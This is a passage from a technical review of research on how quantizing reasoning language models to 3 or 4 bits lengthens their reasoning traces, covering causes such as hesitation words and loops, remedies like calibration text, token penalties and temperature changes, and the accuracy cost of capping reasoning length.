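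| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7% | +276.1% | 68.4% | +32.8% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1% | +48.7% | 74.7% | +19.0% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 55.4% | +292.1% | 64.4% | +60.1% |
| 3 bits, ParoQuant | 66.4% | +24.5% | – | – |

Low precision can make a model write more with little or no loss of accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would miss much of the effect. The 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B scored 74.7%, practically the same as the original, but wrote 19% more. The 4-bit round-to-nearest version scored slightly above the original and wrote 43% more.

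The largest ratios need careful interpretation because one or two benchmarks can greatly raise the average. The 276% increase for Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ weights is the average across six benchmarks: 45% on AIME, 34% on GSM8K, 78% on GPQA-Diamond, 184% on BBH, 358% on LiveCodeBench and 957% on MBPP. Without the two programming benchmarks, the average would be about 85%. On MBPP, the average trace grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 while accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. That is far more than a basic Python exercise should need, so many of these traces had probably fallen into loops. The ratio doesn't distinguish a model that loops until it hits a limit from one that takes 20% longer to reach the right answer, although these are different problems.

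The small ratios are also uncertain, because with one trace per question and at most 100 questions per benchmark, an increase of 4% could easily be chance. Lian and colleagues tabulate reasoning lengths only for the two Qwen3 models, so the evidence on length comes from one model family. Phi-4 scored zero on LiveCodeBench because its answers did not match the expected format. The original Phi-4 scored only 44% on GSM8K, against 73.3% on the much harder AIME, so formatting may have distorted other scores too.

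### Where the extra tokens appear

Lian and colleagues looked more closely at MBPP with 3-bit GPTQ weights. On most exercises, the quantized copies wrote more separate reasoning steps than the originals. The steps were also more repetitive. To measure repetition, they converted each step into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculated the share of steps that were sufficiently similar to at least one other step in the trace. Reading the traces, they found more rechecking and backtracking that did not improve the answers.

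In one example from Liu and colleagues, a quantized model had to find the angle between two vectors, which is 120 degrees. It correctly worked out one of the vectors as (−2, −7, 1), then questioned the result and restated the same three numbers several times. It later calculated a cosine of −0.588 instead of −0.5, which gave an angle of about 126 degrees. In general, they found that quantized models kept the same overall pattern of reasoning as the originals, with occasional calculation errors.

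Reasoning models can write overly long traces even without low precision. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote an average of 6,781 tokens on basic arithmetic and got 69.5% right, while the ordinary Phi-4 model wrote 379 tokens and got 78.9% right. They attribute this overthinking to training. Token inflation from low precision adds to any excess in the original model's traces.

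For Qwen3-30B, Lian and colleagues also divided the questions by whether the original model had answered them correctly. Quantization lengthened outputs more, and more consistently, on questions the original had got right. On those it had got wrong, lengths changed irregularly, and several quantized copies wrote less than the original. Questions that were already too hard therefore do not fully explain the extra tokens. They infer that the quantized model can still reach the answer by valid reasoning but needs more steps.

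Chance could produce part of this split. The original wrote only one trace per question, so its correct answers will include some traces that were short by chance, and its wrong answers some that were long by chance. A copy with slightly different weights would tend to write more in the first case and less in the second, even if low precision had no effect on length. This can't explain why the average length rose over all questions, but it may exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Testing an 8-bit copy, like the one Kaya used as a control for safety labels, would show by how much.

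### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bit width explains most of the apparent conflict. The matching lengths that Liu and colleagues reported at low weight precision were for 4-bit weights. Lian and colleagues' 4-bit copies wrote only 4 to 14% more, except those made with round-to-nearest, and an increase that small is easy to overlook in a chart. At three bits, both groups found longer outputs.

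The limit on output probably matters as well. The earlier study's limit of 32,768 tokens leaves little room for growth on hard problems. Qwen3-4B already averaged 21,307 tokens on AIME at full precision, so its inflation ratio could not exceed 54% under that limit. Lian and colleagues must have allowed far longer traces, since one copy averaged 61,590 tokens on LiveCodeBench. A looping trace that reached the limit in the earlier study could have run several times longer in theirs.

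Liu and colleagues also decoded differently, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which gives a model some chance of leaving a loop by picking a less likely token. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token and can repeat itself indefinitely. This greedy decoding can't be the whole cause of the long outputs, because the 16-bit models also ran at temperature zero and didn't write 50,000 tokens for simple exercises. But it could make the effect of low precision larger than most users would see.

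The studies also used different models. The later one used Qwen3 models from July 2025, while most models in the earlier one had learned to reason by imitating R1. Such distilled models might keep to a familiar length more reliably, but neither study tested this by varying only the type of model. Running Qwen3-4B at three and four bits, with both temperatures and both output limits, could settle much of this.

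### What longer traces cost in time

Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit copies generate each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, so a 4-bit copy takes longer overall once its traces grow by more than 20 to 40%. In the averages above, traces grow by less than 20% for every 4-bit copy except the round-to-nearest ones, so most 4-bit copies should still save time.

Four-bit models are not faster on every task. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to run BBH at 16 bits and 292 seconds at four bits. If the measured speed-up applied to this run, the 4-bit model must have written roughly 23 to 43% more text, which would fit the 28% increase that Lian and colleagues recorded for GPTQ on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit models gave the best accuracy for a given time on LiveCodeBench, but they calculated the time from token counts and Qwen's published speeds, and they found no increase in length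 at four bits.

On a busy server, the delay can grow faster than the reasoning trace. Lian and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B with 64 requests at a time and changed only the length of the reasoning. When traces became 10% longer, the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word rose by a third, from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds, and the server's output fell from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second. A longer trace occupies its place on the server for more steps and leaves less memory for other requests, which have to wait. The test shows the effect of longer traces in general, whatever makes them longer.

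Low precision might also slow down agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling software tools, by making them call tools more often. Lian and colleagues tested this on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using GPTQ and a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per step.

| Copy | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 52.1% | 6,556 | 7.56 |
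| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | 50.9% | 7,425 | 7.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | 31.4% | 7,455 | 7.36 |
| Qwen3-30B, 16 bits | 55.9% | 5,351 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | 54.1% | 5,488 | 7.57 |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits | 47.3% | 6,611 | 7.46 |

The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the extra time comes mainly from longer reasoning between calls. The 3-bit copies' loss of accuracy is more worrying. The smaller one lost 20.7 points here, compared with an average of 5.4 on the six reasoning benchmarks, where it had a much higher length limit. The larger one lost 8.6 points here and almost nothing on those benchmarks. The limit per step may have contributed, in which case low precision and the length limit compounded each other. Tool use may also be more sensitive to low precision, and the two explanations can't be separated without a run at a higher limit.

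### Prompts and penalties

Asking the model to be brief is the simplest remedy. Lian and colleagues tried three such instructions on MBPP with GPTQ-quantized copies of Qwen3-4B. Without any of them, the 16-bit original scored 92% and used 4,692 tokens.

| Instruction | 4 bits: accuracy | 4 bits: tokens | 3 bits: accuracy | 3 bits: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5,380 | 88% | 9,704 |
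| Do not think | 90% | 4,496 | 83% | 7,494 |
| Use as few tokens as possible | 87% | 5,211 | 77% | 6,710 |
| Do not restate earlier steps | 81% | 3,767 | 80% | 7,367 |

At four bits, telling the model not to think removed the extra length in its reasoning traces with no measured loss of accuracy. At three bits, every instruction lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and the traces were still far longer than the original model's. Lian and colleagues consider prompting too unreliable to count as a solution. They did not report results with the same instructions for the 16-bit model, so it is unclear whether the prompts undo the effect of quantization or just shorten any trace.

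A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared in the prompt or the reply. The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. For tokens that have already appeared, the software divides positive scores by a factor r and multiplies negative ones by r. Lian and colleagues tried values of r from 1.1 to 1.4 on AIME. Larger penalties shortened the traces but often lowered accuracy considerably. Mathematical reasoning has to reuse the same numbers and symbols, and the penalty discourages necessary repetition along with the pointless kind.

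### Better sample text

The choice of sample text strongly affects the accuracy of a quantized reasoning model. Liu and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits. Its average accuracy was 28.3% when the sample text was Wikipedia articles and 38.1% when it was the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. The same change improved AWQ by only 1.8 points. A sample unlike the model's own reasoning leads GPTQ to adjust the remaining weights incorrectly.

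Lian and colleagues found an even larger effect on Qwen3-4B's accuracy, and found that the length of its reasoning changed too. At three bits, calibrating GPTQ on mathematical reasoning traces instead of Wikipedia text raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and shortened the average trace from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Programming traces also worked better than general web text or chat. Changing the calibration text adds almost no work, because GPTQ needs a sample anyway.

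In the paper's main results, every copy that needed sample text was prepared with mathematical reasoning traces, so the 49% inflation for 3-bit GPTQ is a favourable case. A 3-bit copy prepared with ordinary text could produce much longer traces and far more wrong answers.

### Training with low precision

Quantization-aware training did best in the comparison by Lian and colleagues. They used DiscQuant, which chooses how to round each weight by training on the model's final output instead of matching each layer separately. At three bits, Qwen3-4B reached 68% accuracy with an average of 9,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens for the 16-bit original.

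The improvement is clearer for length than for accuracy. Compared with GPTQ using mathematical sample text, training reduced the inflation in average length from roughly 43% to 12%. These percentages use average lengths over all six benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the inflation ratio. Accuracy rose by 3 points over the 65% in the same comparison, but by less than 1 point over the 67.1% that Lian and colleagues report for GPTQ in their main results. It is still about 5 points below the original model's accuracy.

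Lian and colleagues suggest that training helps because small errors build up over thousands of tokens and can change when a model stops reasoning. GPTQ reduces the error within each layer but does not measure its effect on a complete trace. Training on reasoning traces with simulated low precision can correct for that effect directly. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers one small model and one training method.

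Kumar, Webb and colleagues found in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* that quantizing a model during reinforcement learning harmed its learning. A developer might therefore get better results by teaching the model to reason at full precision and then adapting it to low precision.

Some developers now train for low precision before release. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, to run with 4-bit weights. When a developer also tests the model at four bits, the published scores apply to the copy that people download. An inflation ratio is harder to obtain because it requires comparison with a 16-bit original, which a model trained for four bits may not have.

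## Why low precision makes models reason longer

Two main explanations have been proposed for why low precision damages long reasoning. One is that small errors accumulate over thousands of tokens, as both Liu and colleagues and Lian and colleagues suspected. The other is that rounding mainly disturbs the points where several next tokens are about equally likely, so the model expresses doubt more often and rechecks work that was already correct. Both could be true of the same model, but they predict that different tokens will change and that different remedies will work.

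### Errors that accumulate

Suppose every token carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of an error that ruins the final answer. A trace of n tokens avoids such an error with probability

(1 − 0.00001)^n

which is 82% for 20,000 tokens. If quantization doubles the error rate, the probability falls to 67%. A change far too small to notice in any single token therefore costs 15 percentage points.

For a trace of 2,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 98% and 96%, so doubling the error rate lowers the result by only 2 percentage points. If errors accumulate in this way, quantization should do less harm when the reasoning is short. This would fit with losses being larger on AIME than on GSM8K, although part of that pattern comes from measuring losses in percentage points.

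The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Neither assumption is realistic, because a misread question causes a series of related errors, and reasoning models often detect an error and go back to correct it.

The formula also doesn't explain longer traces. A model that made a fatal error and carried on would get the answer wrong without writing a longer trace. Additional slips would lengthen the trace only if the model noticed some of them and wrote more to repair them. The extra text should then contain useful corrections, but Lian and colleagues found mostly rechecking that did not improve the answers.

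Rounding errors accumulate most clearly in models that repeatedly reuse their own rounded numbers. *STEPQuant* (2026) studies models with a recurrent state, a memory that they update at every token. When this state was rounded uniformly to four bits, a Kimi model averaged 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar buildup in models that repeatedly apply the same layers to a puzzle such as Sudoku. Each pass adds another error, which moves the computation further from what it would be at full precision.

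In the reasoning models discussed so far, by contrast, the text contains each token the model picks but not the small error in that token's probability. The cached keys and values carry some error forward, but for a given text an error can pass through only as many layers as the model has, however long the trace. Rounding therefore does lasting harm mainly when it changes which token the model picks.

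The final damage also depends on how much an error in one step grows in later steps, which *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measures. Training models on fewer intermediate steps reduced this amplification by factors of 92 and 181. Quantization-aware training made each step less accurate but reduced amplification enough to improve overall performance, whereas the simple formula would have predicted worse performance. This result applies to models trained at low precision, not to models rounded after training.

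### Entropy and divergence

The other explanation depends on how certain the model is at each point in its text. Next-token entropy measures this uncertainty. If p is the probability of each candidate token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the quantized model's probabilities q have moved from the original's:

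KL = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose a model has just written "128 + 64 =" and assigns "192" a probability close to 1 as the next token. Later, it finishes a calculation, and "So" and "Wait" are both plausible next tokens. In both places, rounding raises the logit (the score that is converted into a probability) of the less likely token by 0.5. The table uses natural logarithms.

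| | After "128 + 64 =" | After the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Original's probabilities | "192" 99.3%, another number 0.7% | "So" 60%, "Wait" 40% |
| Entropy | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Quantized model's probabilities | "192" 98.9%, another number 1.1% | "So" 48%, "Wait" 52% |
| KL divergence | 0.001 | 0.031 |

A disturbance of the same size causes about 30 times as much divergence where the model was undecided as it does in the sum. It also makes "Wait" the most likely word at the undecided point, while the sum is still almost certain to come out right.

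### Where the two versions disagree

Lotfi and colleagues looked for this pattern in five real models: QwQ-32B and four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They quantized the models with GPTQ, AWQ and FlatQuant. FlatQuant also lowers the precision of activations and the KV cache.

Lotfi and colleagues fed the same text to the original model and its 3-bit AWQ copy and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. Comparing freely written traces would not have isolated the effect of rounding, because after the first different word the models are continuing different texts. On MATH-500, the probabilities tended to diverge more at positions where the original model's entropy was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

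The average divergence at positions where the quantized model had picked a given token was highest for words such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "maybe", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. The 3-bit copy also wrote 115 tokens from the high-divergence group for every 100 from the low-divergence group, compared with 57 for the original.

The tokens that carry the calculations changed least, which counts against a simple version of accumulation in which every token becomes slightly less reliable. However, the correlation of 0.92 is less informative than it looks because, as the example shows, almost any disturbance of the logits produces more divergence where the model is undecided. Divergence also doesn't measure whether a token became more or less likely, so "wait" could score highly even if rounding made it less likely.

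Lotfi and colleagues give one reason why rounding might make models produce more hesitation words. In the fifth of positions where the model was most uncertain about the next word, hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable candidates as they were elsewhere. A small change in the probabilities can then move one of them to the top.

A small rise in hesitation could also make reasoning much longer, because every recheck creates new points at which the model may hesitate again. If each recheck leads to an average of 0.5 further rechecks, one recheck becomes two in total. With an average of 0.75, one becomes four, and as the average approaches one, the model may never stop.

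### Correct answers that the model abandons

Across 28 quantized copies, Lotfi and colleagues found that those that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the most, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two. That does not show that the extra text causes wrong answers, since a damaged model might struggle and therefore write more. To find out what went wrong, they sorted the incorrect MATH-500 answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into four groups:

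- Overthinking errors: the model reaches the correct solution during its reasoning but does not give it as the final answer.
- Logical errors: the plan is wrong before the model reaches any correct solution.
- Arithmetic errors: the plan is right but a calculation is wrong.
- Other errors, such as badly formatted answers and invented conditions.

In one overthinking error, the problem was to write the largest eight-digit binary number in base 10. The 3-bit copy correctly calculated 255, but then started on several other interpretations of "eight-digit" and never finished.

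Lotfi and colleagues labelled some of the errors by hand, then adjusted a prompt for GPT-5 until its labels agreed with the human ones more than 95% of the time. They used GPT-5 to label the rest. The table gives their counts for 500 questions, with the total for GPTQ calculated from its accuracy.

| Copy | Wrong answers | Overthinking errors | All other errors | Overthinking as a share of the added errors |
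|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72 | 19 | 53 | – |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 103 | 29% |
| 4 bits throughout, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 104 | 47% |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 126 | 62% |

The most extreme of the three cases was 3-bit AWQ, where overthinking errors rose from 19 to 139 and made up 52% of all failures. With GPTQ, most of the added errors were of other kinds, and those other errors roughly doubled in all three cases. Quantization evidently also makes the model worse at planning, calculating or following the format, as one would expect from accumulation.

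The definition may exaggerate the rise in overthinking errors. The AWQ copy wrote about four and a half times as much as the original, and a model that tries many answers is more likely to reach the right one by chance. A judge would label such a trace as overthinking even if the model never had a good reason to stop at the correct answer. Comparing how often each model reaches a correct answer within its first 5,000 tokens would help distinguish overthinking from chance.

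### A penalty on hesitation words

If hesitation words cause the extra length, making them less likely should shorten the traces. Lotfi and colleagues listed 50 such words and subtracted a fixed penalty from their logits at every step. They left out words such as "so" that help a model reach a conclusion. They tried eight penalties, from 0.5 to 4.0. A penalty of 1 reduces a word's odds, relative to words not on the list, to 37% of their previous value.

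For comparison, they applied the same penalties to three other lists of 50 tokens. The results below are averages over six quantized copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and five benchmarks.

| Tokens penalised | Change in reasoning length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation words | 12 to 23% shorter | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Highest-divergence tokens | Shorter at low strengths | Lower at high strengths |
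| Random tokens | Almost none | Almost none |
| Lowest-divergence tokens | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |

Reversing the penalty to make hesitation words more likely lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. This is good evidence that hesitation words cause longer traces rather than merely accompany them.

The comparisons are less demanding than they appear. The model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so 50 random ones would seldom appear in a trace, and penalising them could have little effect. Penalising digits and symbols would disrupt mathematics in any model. A fairer comparison would penalise ordinary words that appear as often as "but" and "wait" and do not express doubt.

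For the 3-bit AWQ copy, the penalty reduced overthinking errors on MATH-500 from 139 to 58. Total errors fell from 265 to 194, still far above the original model's 72. Other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136, so some traces that no longer had overthinking errors failed in another way. Hesitation therefore accounts for a substantial part, but not most, of this copy's lost accuracy.

A penalty that shortens a quantized model's reasoning may shorten any model's reasoning. If hesitation explains the extra length from quantization, the penalty should shorten reasoning more in the quantized copies than in the originals. This table gives the average reduction in length over five benchmarks, at the penalty strength that gave each copy its best accuracy.

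| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 9.2% | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 10.0% | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 8.5% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 9.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Only the smallest model shows a large difference. For the two largest, the penalty shortened the traces of the full-precision originals at least as much as those of the quantized copies. This does not refute the explanation, because quantization had lengthened those models' traces only a little, which left little to undo. Still, the causal evidence about quantization, as opposed to reasoning models in general, comes mostly from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies a tendency that full-precision models already have.

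The penalty also does not restore the original model's behaviour. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 would reduce the quantized model's probability of "Wait" from 52% to 29%, well below the original's 40%. The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of eight penalty strengths on the test questions favours lucky results.

Lotfi and colleagues compiled the list by hand for models that reason in English, and tested it only on mathematics, coding and science. Words that signal pointless doubt in a mathematics problem could mark a useful second thought in another task.

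### Different words for different models

Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RATIO*, replaced the fixed list with one for each model. Their method also measures the direction of the change, which divergence leaves out. They fed the same worked solutions to a full-precision model and to its 3-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies, and calculated for each candidate token

shift = log(probability in the copy) − log(probability in the original)

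A positive shift means that quantization made the token more likely. The final lists include only tokens that had a positive average shift in both copies and occurred often enough for the average to be reliable.

A token that becomes more probable is not necessarily harmful, so the researchers then examined traces that the quantized models had written. They checked whether each token's excess probability was larger when the quantized model failed on a question that the original model had solved, and whether the token was more common in traces that got stuck in a loop. They also read the surrounding text to separate pointless rechecking from useful correction. These checks left 14 to 21 tokens per model.

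"But" and "wait" stayed on the list for nearly every model, which supports the view that rounding pushes models towards words of hesitation and does not only add noise. Other entries were less obvious. "Something" received the largest penalty in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and "thus", which normally introduces a conclusion, had a small penalty in three of the lists.

The size of each penalty depends on how far quantization raised the token's log-odds. In the "So" or "Wait" example, the correction for "Wait" would be exactly 0.5. But Bao and colleagues rescale the penalties so that the median for each model is 1. The method therefore preserves which words need more correction than others, but not the size of the distortion.

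They compared their method with the list from Lotfi and colleagues on five models and averaged the results over five benchmarks. The table shows the results for the 3-bit AWQ copies.

| Model | Fixed list: accuracy | Fixed list: length | RATIO: accuracy | RATIO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | +6.9 points | −32.0% | +9.8 points | −51.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | +2.0 | −10.8% | +1.8 | −21.8% |
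| Distilled Llama 8B | −1.2 | −12.9% | +0.1 | −4.4% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | −1.4 | +3.7% | −0.1 | −12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.7 | −5.3% | +1.1 | −12.9% |

These results are an independent check on the fixed list, which shortened reasoning in nine of ten cases, counting the GPTQ copies, and improved accuracy in eight. Choosing tokens for each model usually shortened the traces further but did not consistently give better answers.

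Which tokens are penalized appears to matter more than the exact size of the penalties. In the AWQ copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, going back to the fixed list of tokens while still tailoring the penalties raised average length from 18,500 tokens to 27,600. In the GPTQ copy, giving every selected token the same penalty of 1 worked slightly better than giving each its own. If the method helped by precisely reversing the effect of rounding, the individual penalties should have made more difference.

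Bao and colleagues did not report how their penalties affected the full-precision models, so it is unclear how much of the shortening would have happened without quantization. Penalizing the tokens they had chosen using AWQ and GPTQ also shortened the traces of a FlatQuant copy by 13%, so the bias towards these words is probably not specific to one quantization method.

### Sampling settings and repetition

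Changing the sampling settings is another test. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the candidate tokens, and top-p removes the least likely ones. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) adjusted both settings to bring a quantized model's probabilities closer to the original's.

They first found that quantization acts somewhat like a higher temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B had the same average entropy as the original at 0.74. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the original's logits, the equivalent temperature was 0.58, almost unchanged. Rounding therefore has a systematic effect that random errors lack. Most of the extra entropy appears where the model is already uncertain. This could explain part of the bias towards hesitation, since spreading out the probabilities makes lower-ranked words more likely.

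Lowering the temperature made this copy worse. The original and the copy had different most likely tokens at 17% of positions, and those positions accounted for 81% of the total divergence. In one example, where a number divisible by 6 and 10 had to be a "common" multiple, the original gave the word "common" a 100% chance and the copy gave it none. Raising the copy's temperature to 1.13 gave "common" a 14% chance. Lowering it would have made the wrong word even more likely.

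Athmaram and colleagues therefore used the original model's probabilities, without an answer key, to choose a temperature of about 1.0 and turn top-p off. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.9% to 52.4%, compared with 95.8% for the original model. The share of replies that reached the length limit, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 83.7% to 42.7%.

Most of the extra length in this copy's reasoning came from loops, and a higher temperature helps a model leave them. The copy, which someone else had published, was unusually poor, but raising the temperature also improved a 3-bit version of Gemma 4 31B from 69.8% to 90.3% on mathematics. It had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, which rarely looped. That model had still lost more than 20 points to quantization, so loops cannot be the only reason accuracy falls.

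The corrected settings did little to reduce hesitation. Athmaram and colleagues picked 14 points where the 3-bit Qwen copy strongly preferred "wait" and the original did not, and had each version continue from there for 400 tokens. The original wrote an average of 8.0 words from the list by Lotfi and colleagues. The copy wrote 18.4 with its usual settings and 18.5 with the corrected ones. Even when the researchers used the original's probabilities to choose the best settings for every token, the copy wrote 15.8.

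These points were selected to show the effect at its strongest, so the figures don't measure how common it is. But at one of them, all 16 of the rounded copy's continuations began with an expression of doubt, compared with none of the original model's 16. Rounding therefore did more there than change a choice between two almost equally likely options.

Loops and hesitation thus seem to be partly separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. The distinction matters when reasoning length is capped, because the cap may do little harm to a model that has already found the answer but may prevent one that is still correcting its mistakes from reaching it.

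## What a cap on reasoning costs, and whether low precision raises the cost

A cap that stops a model mid-reasoning affects only the traces that would have run past it. The accuracy lost depends on how many traces the cap interrupts, how often the model can still answer correctly from an unfinished one, and how often it would have been right if it had continued. Low precision could change all three. Most researchers who study caps have left precision alone, so their results show the effect of a cap by itself.

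### Finished and cut-off traces

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured this cost on 16-bit models. They capped the whole reply, so the reasoning and the answer had to share one allowance. They write the score under a cap as

accuracy = F × accuracy of finished traces + (1 − F) × accuracy of cut-off traces

where F is the share of traces that finish within the cap. On the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces finished, and 99.0% of those gave the right answer. The cut-off traces scored 31.8%, so the total was

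0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%

This necessarily matches the measured score, because the formula only splits an average into two groups. The formula becomes useful when someone estimates its terms from a small sample. Nie and colleagues did so with 20 random samples of 50 questions, and their predictions were typically off by about 3.5 points.

The accuracy of finished traces is as high as 99.0% partly because easy questions need shorter traces and so are more likely to finish under the cap. A looser cap would let harder questions finish too, which would probably lower that accuracy.

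The 31.8% depends on how the experimenters scored replies that were cut off. If a reply had no marked answer, their software took the last number in the text. They report that without this fallback the total drops below 6%. The cut-off replies can't account for the whole drop, because the finished replies contribute 37 points by themselves. The stricter scoring probably also rejected finished replies that were correct but lacked the expected marker.

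They also counted a trace as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. If every trace that stopped before the cap counts as finished, the share that finished is 41.3%. Assuming the added traces were as accurate as the other finished traces, the true score for cut-off traces was about 27%.

With its reasoning trace turned off, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% under the same 512-token cap and used 152 tokens on average. Reasoning matched this mode on GSM8K only when the cap reached 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, reasoning scored 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, against 68.4% without it, and was slightly ahead at 4,096. When only a few hundred tokens are available, turning reasoning off may therefore work better than capping it.

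The longer traces of the newer Qwen3.5 models explain their low scores under a cap better than model size does. Nie and colleagues conclude that a cap hurts larger models more, because Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18.4% at 512 tokens. But Qwen3.5-9B scored even lower, at 15.5%, and the older Qwen3-32B scored 60.0% on a sample of 120 questions, about the same as Qwen3-8B.

### Six models under five caps

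*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training models to write less, but it also reports tests of six existing models under a series of caps. The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) on four sets of competition mathematics problems, including AIME and MATH-500, with larger sets weighted more heavily.

| Model | Average tokens at 32k | 32k cap | 16k | 8k | 4k | 1k |
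|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15,207 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8,472 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 | 7.6 |
| GLM Air 106B | 11,278 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 2.4 |
| Step Flash 196B | 10,147 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 25.8 |
| Hunyuan 3 295B | 9,552 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |

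Qwen 3.6 Plus and Step Flash were equally accurate with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but Qwen's reasoning traces were about 50% longer. At 4,000 tokens, Qwen's accuracy fell by 59 points and Step Flash's by 27. A quantized model that keeps its accuracy but writes longer traces might also lose more under a tight limit than its full-precision version. The evidence is only suggestive, because Qwen and Step Flash differ in much more than trace length.

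Average trace length is also an imperfect guide to how much a cap will reduce accuracy, because the effect depends on how many traces exceed the cap. Gemini wrote the least when the cap was 32,000 tokens, and its average trace on MATH-500 was shorter than Step Flash's. But with a 1,000-token cap, Step Flash solved 48.6% of MATH-500 and Gemini only 16.4%. Step Flash evidently wrote many very short traces and some very long ones.

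The same cap lowers scores more on harder problems. Reducing the limit from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered Qwen3-Next's score by 15 points on MATH-500 and by 67 points on the harder AIME.

### The value of an unfinished trace

In some tests, models did worse when their reasoning was cut short than when they did not reason at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) gave four large models AIME problems with various instructions on how to reason. They capped each condition at between 10% and 70% of the tokens it normally used. At the 50% cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when told to give the answer directly. These two scores come from different token limits, because each cap was a percentage of that condition's usual length.

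Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. But they do not report how many interrupted replies contained an answer, so some of the failures may be replies that gave no answer.

Grok 4.1 was the exception, solving 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the cap may not have limited its reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 tokens, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 5,459 on GPQA.

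Researchers can tell a missing answer from a wrong one by making the model answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B by applying budget forcing to every reply that reached the cap without an answer. The table below shows the results at a cap of about 4,000 tokens. Its last column divides the gain by the share of replies cut off.

| Test | Traces cut off | Gain from forcing an answer | Cut-off traces rescued |
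|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 100% | 8.9 points | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 97.1% | 14.5 points | 15% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.8% | 56.2 points | 59% |

Most of the interrupted traces on GPQA already contained enough for a correct answer, or enough to improve considerably on guessing, but very few on AIME did. The accuracy lost to a cap therefore depends heavily on the task and on whether the software prompts the model for an answer.

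The accuracy lost to a cap also depends on how the answer is produced. Nie and colleagues tested 106 hard MATH-500 problems on which every trace ran past 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% with ordinary scoring and 35.8% when they passed the unfinished trace back to the model in its direct-answer mode. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares four ways of answering from a partial trace, over 35 pairs of model and benchmark. The best of them, an answering model called Jev, beat a forced answer by 8.4 points at 500 tokens and by 3.2 points at 2,000. The gap narrowed mainly because fewer traces were cut off at the larger limit.

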